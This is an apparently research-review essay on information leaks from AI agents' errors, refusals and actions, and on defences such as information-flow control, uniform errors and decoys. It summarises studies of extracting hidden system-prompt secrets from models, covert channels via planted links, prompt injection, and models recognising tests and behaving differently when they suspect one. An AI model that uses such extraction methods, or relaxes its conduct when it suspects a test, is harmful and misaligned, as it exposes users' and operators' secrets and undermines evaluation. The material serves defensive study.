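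Bayes' rule shows how weak an answer from a site can be as evidence of a real connection. Suppose an agent trusts instructions that say it is in a simulation, so it gives a real connection a probability of only 1%. Suppose also that a site would certainly answer over a real connection and would answer half the time in a simulation. An answer then raises the probability of a real connection to about 2%. The agent would need seven independent clues of that strength to get above 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a false statement from an operator can outweigh a good deal of accurate evidence from tools.

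Agents can also start with a wrong belief about a hidden system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in the Hugging Face incident put much of their effort into a check that they wrongly believed the hidden scoring program would make. They had read about the check in a paper on the evaluation.

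Sometimes the problem may be how a model weighs evidence, and a clearer error message may not correct reasoning that favours a convenient conclusion. After an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model performed unusually poorly on evaluations of "biased reasoning" and of recklessness or willingness to probe boundaries. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the model's training, though it reports that biased reasoning has decreased across its production models over time.

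### Recognising a test

Researchers have studied in detail what models believe about one aspect of their surroundings, whether they are in a test or in real use. They call the ability to tell the difference evaluation awareness. It matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may behave well because it expects someone to be checking, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

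*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple classifier could distinguish tests from real use based on models' internal activity, even though nobody had explicitly trained the models to make the distinction. The study also suggests that models may easily recognize current deception tests as artificial. But finding this information inside a model doesn't show that the model acts on it, or which clues produced it.

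Li and colleagues directly asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use; 413 were from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, which means even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would put about one pair in nine in the wrong order. Among the closed models, the newest from each company scored highest.

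Some of the models' apparent skill at recognising tests came from differences between the AI models that had produced the transcripts. Which model produced a real transcript should have made no difference to its rating, but in one experiment it accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Every judge, including those from other companies, generally rated Claude models' transcripts as more like real use. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction for this effect.

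Agents' transcripts may contain more clues than ordinary chats. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which the best score was 0.83 overall but 0.95 on agents' transcripts. Tool results could explain some of that gap, since an imitation tool may fail in ways that a real one would not. But both scores reflect everything in the transcripts, so the effect of tool results can't be separated out. The models were also asked about finished transcripts, which is different from becoming suspicious during a task.

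*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion that comes from the task from suspicion that comes from the environment. A model given a high-stakes job that nobody would yet give it in practice can reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the tools are. An implausible error message would cause the second kind of suspicion. Better imitation of real failures could reduce that kind, but it would do little about suspicion that comes from the task. To separate the two, AISI collected examples of tasks from real use so that it could compare similar tasks in different environments.

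Models also mistake real use for a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports, as an informal observation, that this mostly happened when users were trying out a model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. These requests look like tests because both involve testing in a sense. On all three of the study's measures of evaluation awareness, the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in simulations of ordinary use were within 2.6 times the rates in real use.

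As with the sandbox classifier, false alarms could easily outnumber correct suspicions, because tests are rare. If one conversation in a thousand were a test, and a model recognised 90% of tests but also wrongly suspected 5% of real conversations, fewer than 2% of its suspicions would be right. A model that relaxed its standards whenever it suspected a test would therefore relax them mostly with real users.

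### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies both varies only the failure signals and measures what an agent learns from them about the system behind its tools. Xu and Wu's experiment comes closest because it varied only the error text, but it measured whether agents repaired the fault. An agent can repair a fault without understanding the system or give up despite understanding it. OpenAI's findings come from observing agents whose tasks, tools and working time varied together.

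To fill this gap, researchers would have to give agents the same task and the same hidden system, and vary only whether a failure produced a detailed message, only an error code, a uniform error or no response. Afterwards, they could ask each agent what it had concluded about the system and compare its answers with the actual system. Asking beforehand would spoil the result by giving the agent a reason to explore. They would also need to record the agents' calls to separate what agents learned by accident while debugging from what they went looking for.

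The comparison would need a control group of agents that encountered no failures, because a model already knows a lot about how people usually build systems. Suppose a company might be using any of eight database products. A model that knows which ones are popular might name the right one 40% of the time without seeing an error, and 80% of the time after reading detailed messages. By Smith's measure, which compares the chance of a correct guess before and after, the messages have leaked one bit. A researcher who assumed the model began with a one-in-eight chance would put the leak at about 2.7 bits, and would wrongly credit the error messages with some of what the model already knew.

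## What can an outsider learn by watching how an agent refuses, fails or acts?

Outsiders can also observe an agent itself. Its refusals and actions depend on things they can't see, such as its instructions, the user's request and the files it has read. Each response or action can therefore work as an oracle for that information, even if the agent never repeats it.

### When a refusal depends on the secret

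Developers usually give a language model a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the user's first message and is normally hidden from the user. Suppose a company's system prompt forbids its assistant to discuss a project called Heron. The assistant says it has no information when an outsider asks about an invented project, but says it can't discuss the subject when asked about Heron. The refusal confirms that Heron exists, just as an "incorrect password" error confirms that a username exists. An assistant that declined every question about company projects would not reveal this.

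System prompts sometimes contain more than project names, and OWASP warns developers not to put database credentials or connection strings in them because a model may reveal its instructions. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) measured how many models do this, in a study called Nevan. They tested 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, using a list fixed on 6 October 2026. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it or confirm guesses about it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to persuade the model to reveal the code. They counted a leak only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

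The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Another 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio, so the agent succeeded with 86% of the models that could answer. It also obtained the code from four models released after the researchers fixed the list. It failed with 50 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but succeeded with many older models from the same companies. Of the 300 successful conversations, 170 involved a language other than English, usually French. But the agent tried French first, so the study doesn't show that French works better than other languages.

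The 82% is the share of models that leaked at least once under varied and persistent attempts, not the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The code was also meaningless, and Serpa and colleagues point out that a model might protect a credit card number differently.

In all these cases the secret appeared explicitly in the model's output. An appendix to the study describes a leak through refusals alone. The researchers gave three models a harmless copying task, and in some versions the text to copy included a three-character fragment of the code. They ran each version 20 times and counted refusals.

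| Model | No fragment | Fragment with one letter's case changed | Exact fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

MiMo-v2.6-Pro is one of the 50 models that never revealed the code, yet its refusals depended on what the code was, probably because it had been ordered to protect it. A model that declines to repeat part of a secret has to treat that part differently from other text, and an outsider can see the difference. Some of MiMo's replies even explained that an item overlapped with confidential information, so a single reply was enough to show that something was hidden. DeepSeek's refusals gave no reason, so an outsider could only discover this by comparing replies.

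Twenty attempts per version is a small sample, but the main effect is unlikely to be chance. If the fragment made no difference, a gap as large as MiMo's (8 refusals against none) would appear in about one in 300 experiments. MiMo's apparent sensitivity to letter case (8 refusals against 3) could easily be chance, but DeepSeek's (10 against none) is unlikely to be. Gemini never refused in these tests, which is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The researchers tested only one fragment of one code and did not recover a whole code this way.

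### What an agent's choices give away

An outsider can learn from an agent's actions without exchanging a message with it. Suppose an insurer's agent contacts a repair garage about a routine claim and a fraud investigator about a suspicious one. Anyone who can see which service the agent contacts knows whether the insurer considers the claim suspicious. If the agent contacts both, the order may show which possibility it considered more likely. If it reads the claim and contacts neither, it may have rejected the claim at once.

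Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, call this kind of leak a behavioural covert channel. They studied an attacker who runs a website and can place a link to it on a page the agent reads. The site offers several links on different subjects, and the one the agent follows suggests what its user wants to know. The attacker sees only the requests to this site, none of which contains the user's question.

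The researchers compared six signals in a test with four options, one of which matched what the agent was looking for, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. The last column covers only the trials in which the agent produced a signal.

| Signal | Agent produced a signal | Attacker read it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Which link the agent requests | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Whether it makes a request | 95.8% | 89.6% |
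| How many requests it makes | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| The order of its requests | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| How much data it fetches | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| How long it waits | 87.3% | 58.6% |

Identifying one of four equally likely options takes two bits. If the attacker's mistakes fall evenly on the other three options, the agent's choice of link reveals about 1.6 bits and its waiting time about 0.4. The count and order of requests are less reliable because agents vary in how they plan and handle requests, and network delays disturb the timing. Even the choice of link is harder to interpret when there are more options, and the attacker's accuracy fell to 50% with 16.

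An attacker can learn more by offering the agent a series of increasingly specific choices. Liang and colleagues tested this on four agents, each running three models. The tasks were 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 378 turns of conversation with 26 invented users. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of the attacker's conclusions that were right) and recall (the share of the true facts that the attacker found) into a score of at most 1. The average was 0.89 for the concepts in the StackExchange questions and 0.80 for the users' profiles, after about six rounds of choices per question.

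These averages leave out attempts that produced no usable signal, which made up 6% of attempts on StackExchange and 17% on the conversations. When the researchers counted those attempts as zero for Codex running GPT-5.5, its StackExchange score was still 0.81. The score dropped to 0.10 when they replaced the agent's real choices with random ones, so the information came from the choices and not from lucky guesses by the model that interpreted them.

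The experiment also favored the attacker because the researchers ran the tasks beforehand to see which pages the agents visited early, then added the link to about 2,600 of those pages. A real attacker would have to guess where a particular agent will go, and would succeed less often. That advantage has less effect on how much an agent reveals once it arrives.

### What encrypted traffic shows

A network operator between the user and the agent can watch their traffic without controlling any website. Encryption hides the contents but leaves the size, direction and timing of packets visible. AgentPrint, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, uses a neural network to find patterns in the encrypted traffic between users and agents in the cloud.

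Liang and colleagues re-ran AgentPrint for comparison on 10,536 traffic recordings. They trained it on 80% of these and tested it on the rest, with no question or user appearing in both sets. It picked the right broad category of private information 43% of the time on StackExchange and 16% on the conversations. These figures concern what the user was asking about, so they don't show how well an observer could tell one agent product from another.

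An observer who can also see the names of the websites an agent visits may do better. A method that uses those names reached an F1 of 0.73 on StackExchange but only 0.08 on the conversations, where it had to infer traits of the user. A third method was right about 68% of the time on both sets, but it requires the attacker to plant instructions that change the agent's traffic. The researchers adapted all three methods to their own test environment, which may have weakened them. Each score also measures something different, so the scores can't be used to rank the methods.

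### Copying a secret and acting on it

A filter that searches outgoing messages for sensitive text can't catch these leaks, because the agent never sends that text. Information-flow control instead labels data by sensitivity and checks where the data, and anything derived from it, may go.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues applied the idea to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). In their simplest scheme, data is either secret or public, and anything derived from both is secret. A finer label lists the people who may read an item. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, a program outside the language model checks the data's labels and stops the call if it would send the data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. A second set of labels records whether data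 comes from a trusted source. With suitable policies, their system, Fides, stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which web pages, emails and other content contain instructions meant to hijack an agent.

The guarantee such a system offers depends on which information flows it counts as leaks. Fides aims for explicit secrecy, which prevents an agent from copying secret data into places where an unauthorised observer can see it. Noninterference is stronger because it requires that secret data have no effect on what the observer sees, including which actions the agent takes.

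Costa and colleagues express the difference by comparing two states of the stored data, *d₁* and *d₂*, that look the same to the observer and differ only in their secrets. They write this as *d₁* =_L *d₂*. Let *g* be the effect of one particular sequence of actions that the agent might take. Explicit secrecy requires that for every such sequence:

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

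Noninterference makes the same demand of the agent as a whole, including its choice of actions. If *P* is the effect of running the entire agent:

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P(d_1) =_L P(d_2)$$

Suppose the insurer's agent has two outside tools that take no input. One requests a public list of garages and the other a public list of investigators. The agent opens a confidential claim and requests the list of investigators if the claim is marked suspicious, or the list of garages if it isn't.

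An agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for a fixed sequence of actions, the messages it sends don't depend on the secret. The requests for the list of investigators and the list of garages both meet this condition, because neither copies anything from the claim. Noninterference lets the sequence of actions change with the secret. The agent fails this condition because it requests the list of investigators for a suspicious claim and the list of garages for a routine one. An observer who knows this rule and sees the request learns whether the claim is suspicious, which is exactly one bit of information if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

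### Is noninterference too restrictive?

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that noninterference would be too restrictive for agents, because in practice it would forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects after a call that might read a secret. They regard explicit secrecy as a practical compromise and note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system for tracking data on phones, use the same compromise.

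The insurer's agent supports their argument, because once it had opened a claim, it couldn't contact a garage or an investigator and so couldn't do its job. An agent that acts on private information will usually reveal something about it, and the user often wants it to act anyway.

Their description of what leaks as "limited information" is harder to accept. It is true of a single decision, but Liang and colleagues reconstructed much of a user's question from about six decisions. An ordinary program has a fixed set of branches that its developers can review, whereas a website can create new branches for an agent by offering it new links. When Liang and colleagues tested their attack against Fides, the attack's F1 score fell only from 0.89 to 0.87 on StackExchange questions and from 0.80 to 0.77 on user profiles.

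That test is not entirely fair to Fides. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are public, but the attack tries to recover those messages. Liang and colleagues labelled the messages confidential in their version, but the agent could evidently still browse, since 92% of attempts on StackExchange produced a usable signal. A stricter policy that blocked every web request could have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the agent from doing its research.

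Some defences fall between the two guarantees. Liang and colleagues built one that downloads everything a page links to, whatever the user asked, and lets the agent choose among local copies. The attacker's F1 dropped to 0.39 for both StackExchange questions and user profiles. The attacker still found 91% of the concepts in the StackExchange questions, but it also inferred so many wrong ones that only 29% of its conclusions were right. The agent downloaded more than four times as many pages and used 1.1 to 1.3 times as much text from the language model. This works for reading web pages because an unnecessary download does little harm. An insurer couldn't hide which customers it suspects by sending an investigator to all of them.

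### Two systems that track more than copying

Two systems from 2026 show that agents can control some of the information their choices leak while still using outside tools. Neither system provides full noninterference as described and tested.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has the language model write a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan uses a small language with explicit branches and loops, so a checker can determine what each step depends on. If a branch depends on secret data, the checker treats every step inside it as secret too. In the insurer's case, both requests would count as secret, and the checker would reject a plan that sent either one to a public service. The checker examines both branches before the agent opens the claim, so a rejection reveals nothing about the claim.

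Failures can still leak information, because SPA abandons the rest of a plan when a tool fails. Suppose a plan first runs a tool that fails only on suspicious claims and then requests the public list of garages. The request contains no secret data and isn't inside a branch, so it passes the check under the published rules. If the request never arrives, an observer who knows the plan can infer that the earlier step may have failed. The program that printed numbers until it reached a secret leaked information in a similar way, through where its output stopped. Girrens and Wang also exclude side channels in the underlying software and hardware that SPA has to trust.

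On AgentDojo, the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 53% to 29% when the researchers switched on SPA's checks. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to a rule that stops content from untrusted sources from influencing important actions. Many ordinary tasks depend on such content, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email. Because the drop doesn't isolate the effect of protecting secrets, it is weak support for the view that tracking secret-dependent branches is too restrictive.

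*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow control to shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict before they run. The system records which files a command opens and which servers it contacts, combines their labels into one label for the whole command, and checks that label before letting a network request out. The check therefore applies whether the command copied a secret into the request or only used the secret to decide which request to make.

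Flowsh also counts an attempt to create, rename or delete a file as reading the file names in that directory, because the attempt can reveal whether the file exists even if it fails. It gives error text the same label as the command's ordinary output. If the agent's own software tracks these labels, an error that depends on a confidential directory will restrict what the agent can send out in later commands.

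The policy that Kim and colleagues tested has an exception, however. A command may send confidential data to any destination that isn't blocked outright, provided that everything it has read comes from trusted sources. The rationale is that a disclosure must be intentional if no untrusted source could have influenced it. If the insurer marked its claim files as trusted, a shell command could still leak the bit by requesting one list or the other. The researchers say operators can remove the exception, but expect this to cause more approval requests and leave fewer tasks completed without a person's help.

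In their tests, when nobody was available to approve blocked actions, the agent completed all 15 runs that used confidential data from trusted sources only, where the exception applied. It completed only 6 of the 27 runs that also involved untrusted data, where the exception did not apply. When someone could approve legitimate actions, it completed 21 of those 27 and needed an average of about 2.5 approvals per completed task. The two groups of runs contained different tasks, so the exception may not explain the whole difference.

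## Which defences reduce what failures reveal, and at what cost?

Information-flow control restricts what an agent may pass on after it has read something. An operator can also act earlier, by reducing what a failed request reveals. Allowing fewer distinguishable answers (*k*) or fewer questions (*n*) lowers the limit of *n* · log₂ *k* bits. An operator can also make the answer independent of the secret, or give a false answer.

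### Uniform errors and a private log

A tool with a uniform error writes the full cause of each failure to a private log. The caller gets only a short message and a reference number that support staff can use to find the log entry. MITRE recommends that error messages contain only details useful to the intended audience and not reveal how the program detected the error.

Uniform error messages mostly fail for reasons other than their wording. Developers write them for the failures they expect. An unexpected failure, such as running out of memory, can bypass the developers' code, and the programming language or web server then produces its own message. MITRE therefore also advises setting safe default error pages and deliberately triggering rare conditions during testing, though it warns that there may be too many to test them all.

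The log then becomes a target. MITRE lists a product that stored administrator credentials in a log file readable by every user of the machine. An agent with a shell or a log-search tool might also be able to read such a file and recover all the detail that the uniform error removed.

Even an error's reference number can reveal information. If the numbers go up by one with each error, a caller can trigger two errors an hour apart and work out how many other failures the system had in between. If each number starts with a code for the cause, errors with different causes no longer look the same. Random numbers avoid both problems.

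When error messages no longer explain failures, anyone who has to get past one needs help from a person with access to the log. An agent working overnight may have to wait until morning for an explanation that the old message would have included.

### Hiding that something exists, or why access failed

The HTTP standard allows a web server that refuses a request to return 404 ("not found") instead of 403 ("forbidden"). MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, describes this as an option for owners who don't want to acknowledge that a resource exists to people without sufficient privileges. The 404 is still technically true, because the standard defines it to mean that the server either found nothing or is unwilling to disclose what it found.

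A server that returns 404 to hide a secret document has to conceal it in every response. If the server switches to 410 (the HTTP code for something permanently gone) after the document is deleted, it reveals that the document used to exist. Response times can also reveal that a document exists if the server takes longer to check permissions on a real document than to find that there is none.

Returning "not found" instead of "forbidden" also causes problems for honest callers. An agent that gets "forbidden" can ask its user for access, but one that gets "not found" may assume it has the wrong name and try others, which looks like probing, or create a duplicate of an existing document. Browsers and proxies may also cache the 404 response, so a user who later gains access could keep seeing "not found" for a while.

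AWS encodes the reason for some refusals so that the caller can't read it. According to AWS's *decode_authorization_message*, certain operations return an encoded message with the 403 error because the details can include privileged information that the requester should not see. Anyone with a specific permission can ask AWS to decode the message, which shows who requested what and whether a rule explicitly forbade the request or no rule allowed it. Staff don't have to search a log because the error includes these details. But an agent whose role includes the decoding permission can read its own refusals in full.

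AWS has been adding detail to its access-denied errors for callers inside the same organisation. Since 2021 these errors have given the type of policy responsible, but a customer with many policies of that type still had to check each one. In January, AWS (2026) announced that the errors would also include the policy's identifier, called an ARN. Classmethod's *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026) reported that AWS's storage service, S3, followed in August. AWS shows the identifier only to callers in the same account or organisation as the policy, and reading the policy itself still requires permission.

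This saves developers time without telling outsiders anything new, but an agent hijacked inside the account counts as an insider. Even a bare identifier can reveal a little about how an organisation arranges its accounts. The one in an example from AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* contains the number of an account other than the caller's.

### Equalising response times

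Identical messages can still arrive at different times. *Queuing for Secrets* (Bozzolan, Olliaro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a website that takes longer to build a member's profile page than a page denying access. The response time can then reveal whether a visitor is logged in, which on a specialist clinic's website could show that the visitor is a patient.

Heavy traffic makes it harder to tell logged-in from logged-out requests by their response times. Bozzolan and colleagues measured these times on their own installation of WordPress, a popular program for running websites. At 40% of capacity, 100 measurements separated the two kinds of request better than 16 did. At 70%, even 100 measurements left them hard to distinguish. But the researchers also found that an attacker who models the effect of the load does better than one who compares raw times, so a busy server isn't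 reliable protection.

A more deliberate defence is to delay every response until the slowest would have finished, or to release responses only at a few fixed times. Waiting for the slowest can add a long delay, because one rare case sets the wait for every response. *Robust and Efficient Elimination of Cache and Timing Side Channels* (2015) describes a scheme that ignores a small fraction of test measurements when it sets the target time. It also describes how careless padding can leak information. A program that waits by repeatedly checking the clock can stop only at one of those checks, so its exact stopping time still depends slightly on how long the original work took. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) instead describes a method that guarantees a limit on the slowdown but allows a small leak.

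A quick response can also speed up other responses. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) studies this in services that run language models. Such a service can cache the results of processing recent text, so that a later request that starts with the same text skips the work. If customers share the cache, a quick response shows that somebody recently sent that text. Several published defences delay the quick response so that it looks like an ordinary one.

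Sun and Xiao found that the saved time then shows up in the timing of other requests. The service processes requests in a queue, so when one skips some work, those behind it finish earlier. In one test, reusing 1,024 tokens (small units of text) for one request made all 16 later requests in the queue finish 68 or 69 milliseconds early. An attacker whose own requests are in the queue can detect this.

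Sun and Xiao measured success as the attacker's "advantage", which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text was in the cache minus the probability of giving that answer when it wasn't. Guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. When a defence disguised only the quick response, an attacker with a single attempt still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. Random delays reduced this to 0.1 on an idle system only when they averaged 9 to 16 times the time caching saved, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. They ran these tests on their own equipment and did not measure any commercial service.

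Randomness did little in another recent test. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that analyses the size and timing of a language model's encrypted traffic. Random padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and extra packets at random intervals lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. These figures come from a model chosen partly because the defences worked poorly on it, so they don't represent the average case.

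Sun and Xiao also proved a limit on what any disguise can achieve. Suppose *k* other accounts have sent a text, the attacker's advantage is at most *ε*, and the service counts waits of up to *R* seconds. Sharing that text can then shorten an ordinary customer's average wait by at most:

$$R \cdot k \cdot \varepsilon$$

With a ten-second maximum, five other accounts and an advantage of 0.01, the customer gains at most half a second. If the advantage must be zero, the customer gains nothing, and only the provider benefits from the saved work.

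A tool server with a queue could have a similar problem. If a quick refusal lets the server start the next request sooner, delaying only the refusal message doesn't change that. To hide this, the server would also have to delay the next request.

### Removing the check

If a program disguises the result of a secret-dependent check, a later change to the code can expose the result again, as happened in OpenSSL after the Lucky Thirteen attack. Sometimes the designer can ensure that the program never makes the check for an unauthorised caller.

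Authenticated encryption can stop padding errors from revealing information. In one common form, the sender computes an authentication tag from the ciphertext, and the receiver checks the tag before decrypting anything. An attacker without the key has only a negligible chance of producing a valid tag for an altered message, so the receiver rejects altered messages before it looks at their padding. Because the attacker already knows the message will be rejected, the number of possible answers, *k*, is 1, and each query reveals log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Older versions of TLS checked the padding before the tag.

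A file tool can avoid revealing which files exist by checking permission before it touches the disk. If an agent may read only a folder called "public", the tool can compare the requested path with that rule and refuse everything outside the folder. The refusal depends only on the path and the rule, so its wording and timing are the same whether or not the file exists. The tool can also give the real reason, "outside your folder", which is more useful to an honest agent than a misleading "not found". It needs a safe way to handle symbolic links, because one inside "public" might lead somewhere else.

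For language-model services, Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for groups of users who don't trust one another. The application should mark the boundaries between groups, since the provider sees only accounts and may not know which people share one. Separate caches lead to repeated work. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that separating users' caches lengthened the typical wait for a response to begin by about 45% in tests of one model under moderate load.

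Some checks have to stay. A login page must check whether a password is correct, so its response will depend on the password however carefully the developer writes the page. In such cases the operator can still limit the number of attempts.

### Counting failures

A limit on attempts does little to protect small facts, which can be inferred in a few tries, so operators can also watch for unusual patterns of failure. But honest agents fail repeatedly too, which makes probing harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

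A defence can distinguish retries from a search for hidden names because a retry repeats the same request, while a search involves many different ones. Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, uses a version of this idea to protect shared caches. To reconstruct a private text from response times, an attacker has to try many continuations of the same opening words. Mirage counts the new continuations that follow each sensitive opening, gradually lowers the count over time, and starts to delay responses when the count passes a threshold. Wrong guesses also add to the count, so they bring the attacker closer to the threshold.

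In tests on 500 samples and three models, Mirage made three known attacks almost no better than guessing. It did so without delaying every response, which would have cancelled time savings of up to 73%. A tool could apply the same logic by counting the distinct names that fail, so ten failed attempts to fetch the same report would count only once.

Mirage does not claim to hide what guesses below the threshold reveal. That may be acceptable for a long private text, but a caller with a shortlist of likely server names could finish guessing before reaching the threshold. Mirage also disguises only the response, so the effect on the queue that Sun and Xiao measured could remain. Mirage keeps each count per text, not per user, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts, but honest users of the same text get slower responses after an attack.

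An attacker can also imitate honest customers. Sun and Xiao give the example of customers who send batches of long documents for classification. If the attacker's requests match theirs in timing, length and type of account, a rule based on those features can't block the attacker without blocking these customers at the same rate.

Harmless software can also look suspicious. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) treated a burst of "not found" errors as one sign that a client might be an attacker. A harmless program that followed links around the test websites was flagged as a suspect in 2 of 117 runs, both times because one site's broken links produced a burst of errors. The program didn't log in, search or upload anything, so this is weak evidence of how often real users would trigger false alarms.

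Agents may set off more alerts than people, because some respond to an impossible task by exploring. When an alert is based only on failures, it is therefore better to slow the client down or ask a person to look than to cut the client off. A rate limit shared by several callers can let one caller infer what the others are doing, as SAD DNS showed.

### Decoys and false answers

A decoy is a fake service, file or credential that no legitimate user should need, so its use suggests an attack. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), two groups independently introduced decoys aimed at language-model attackers in late 2024. Both hid instructions in the decoy's responses, one intended to make the attacking agent reveal itself and the other to make it sabotage its own work.

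Decoys stop few attacks if the attacker can still reach the real weakness. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) placed an adaptive decoy beside a vulnerable web page and tested eight attacking agents, each with two models. Without a defence, the agents succeeded in 46 of 48 runs. A decoy with fixed responses reduced this to 44, and the adaptive one to 38. Two of the eight agents accounted for most of the reduction with the adaptive decoy.

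*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the effect of a decoy from the effect of fixing the weakness. A small model attacked each of three versions of a test service in 20 sessions.

| Version of the service | Records stolen | Attacker detected and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging page gives away a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page is gone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page gives out a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

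Removing the real key accounted for all the measured prevention, and the fake key added detection. With only 20 sessions, the true success rate could still be up to about 16% in either protected version. In earlier single runs, a different model had ignored decoys and gone straight to the real leak beside them, so Ghifiardi put the fake key where the attacker had to look.

In a defence tested by Roh and colleagues, a router sent all of a client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application once the client used a decoy or attacked a predicted weak point. Successful attacks on the real application by Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 26 of 40 tasks to 5. Successful attacks by ARTEX, a framework that criminals and spies have used, fell from 20 of 40 to none, although only 31 of the 40 runs with this defence were valid. Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked on the copy. The researchers didn't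 compare this defence with refusing the client's later requests, which might have protected the real application just as well.

False answers can also mislead an attacker. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys. But attackers can look for signs of deception, as the attacking agent introduced in *Rouxii* (2026) does. *Say Shibboleth* reports that this agent correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its prompt listed clues, and 19% of the time when it didn't. *Rouxii* found no explicit mechanism for recognising decoys in the other attack frameworks it examined. Many current attackers may therefore be easy to fool, but adding clues to a prompt takes little effort.

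Decoys can also catch legitimate agents. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a fake one it found on the debugging page, and lost its access. The usual assumption that only attackers touch decoys is weaker for agents, which may pick up anything that looks useful. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence of an attack, and keeping the response narrow and reversible, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes.

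The other two systems could do more damage after a mistake. Roh and colleagues' router never moves a client back, so an honest user who reached the copy would stay there and might enter real work into a fake system. Wang and colleagues' decoy is designed to get the caller to hand over its API key, a credential for an outside service, and it succeeded in 9 of 48 runs. An honest agent that reached the decoy could also lose its key. The researchers plan to measure interference with legitimate users but haven't yet done so.

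A false error can do harm even without a decoy. If a tool reports a full disk to hide a blocked write, an honest agent may delete files to make room. Reporting "Not available" is safer because it gives the agent no false cause to act on.

### Redesigning one tool's errors

Suppose a shipping company gives its agents a tool that looks up parcels by number. The tool has six error messages, some of which reveal restricted customers, a customs filter and an old archive server. An agent needs to distinguish two of the errors, because one means it should correct its request and the other means it should wait. For any of the other four, it should check the number once and then ask a person.

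| Original error | New message |
|---|---|
| Parcel number must have eight digits | Use an eight-digit parcel number. |
| Database overloaded | Busy. Repeat this lookup in 30 seconds. |
| No such parcel | Not available. Check the number. If it is right, give the user this reference. |
| Parcel belongs to a restricted customer | Same as for "no such parcel" |
| Customs filter blocked the record | Same as for "no such parcel" |
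| Record is on the old archive server | Same as for "no such parcel" |

The maximum information in one failed call falls from

$$\log_2 6 \approx 2.6 \text{ bits} \quad \text{to} \quad \log_2 3 \approx 1.6 \text{ bits}.$$

The fall is exactly one bit because the number of messages has halved. Over ten failed calls, the maximum falls from about 26 bits to 16, or from about 60 million possible sequences of errors to 59,049. A successful lookup also reveals information, and if the company counts all successes as one more outcome, the number of outcomes falls from seven to four and the maximum per call falls from 2.8 bits to 2.

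How the company groups the errors matters more than the number of messages. If it kept "restricted customer" separate and merged other errors until three messages remained, the maximum would still be 1.6 bits, but callers could still find out which parcels belonged to restricted customers. In the design above, the format message reveals nothing hidden because it depends only on the agent's own input and a published rule. The "busy" message reveals something about the load, which the company may not mind.

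That holds only if "busy" doesn't depend on the parcel. If restricted parcels had their own database, a "busy" reply for one parcel but not another could reveal which database held each. The tool should check whether it is busy before it looks up a particular number. The customs filter may also add a delay, so the four merged errors need similar response times too.

A caller's outside knowledge can undo part of the merger. Someone who copies a number from a real parcel label knows that the parcel exists, so "not available" can't mean "no such parcel", and one of the other three explanations must be true. They can't tell which one, but they can tell that something about the parcel is unusual.

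### When a short message is enough

The parcel tool's format message could probably be even shorter, because Xu and Wu's agents hardly needed explanations of faults in their own calls. A company could merge that error too and lose little, provided the tool's description gives the format.

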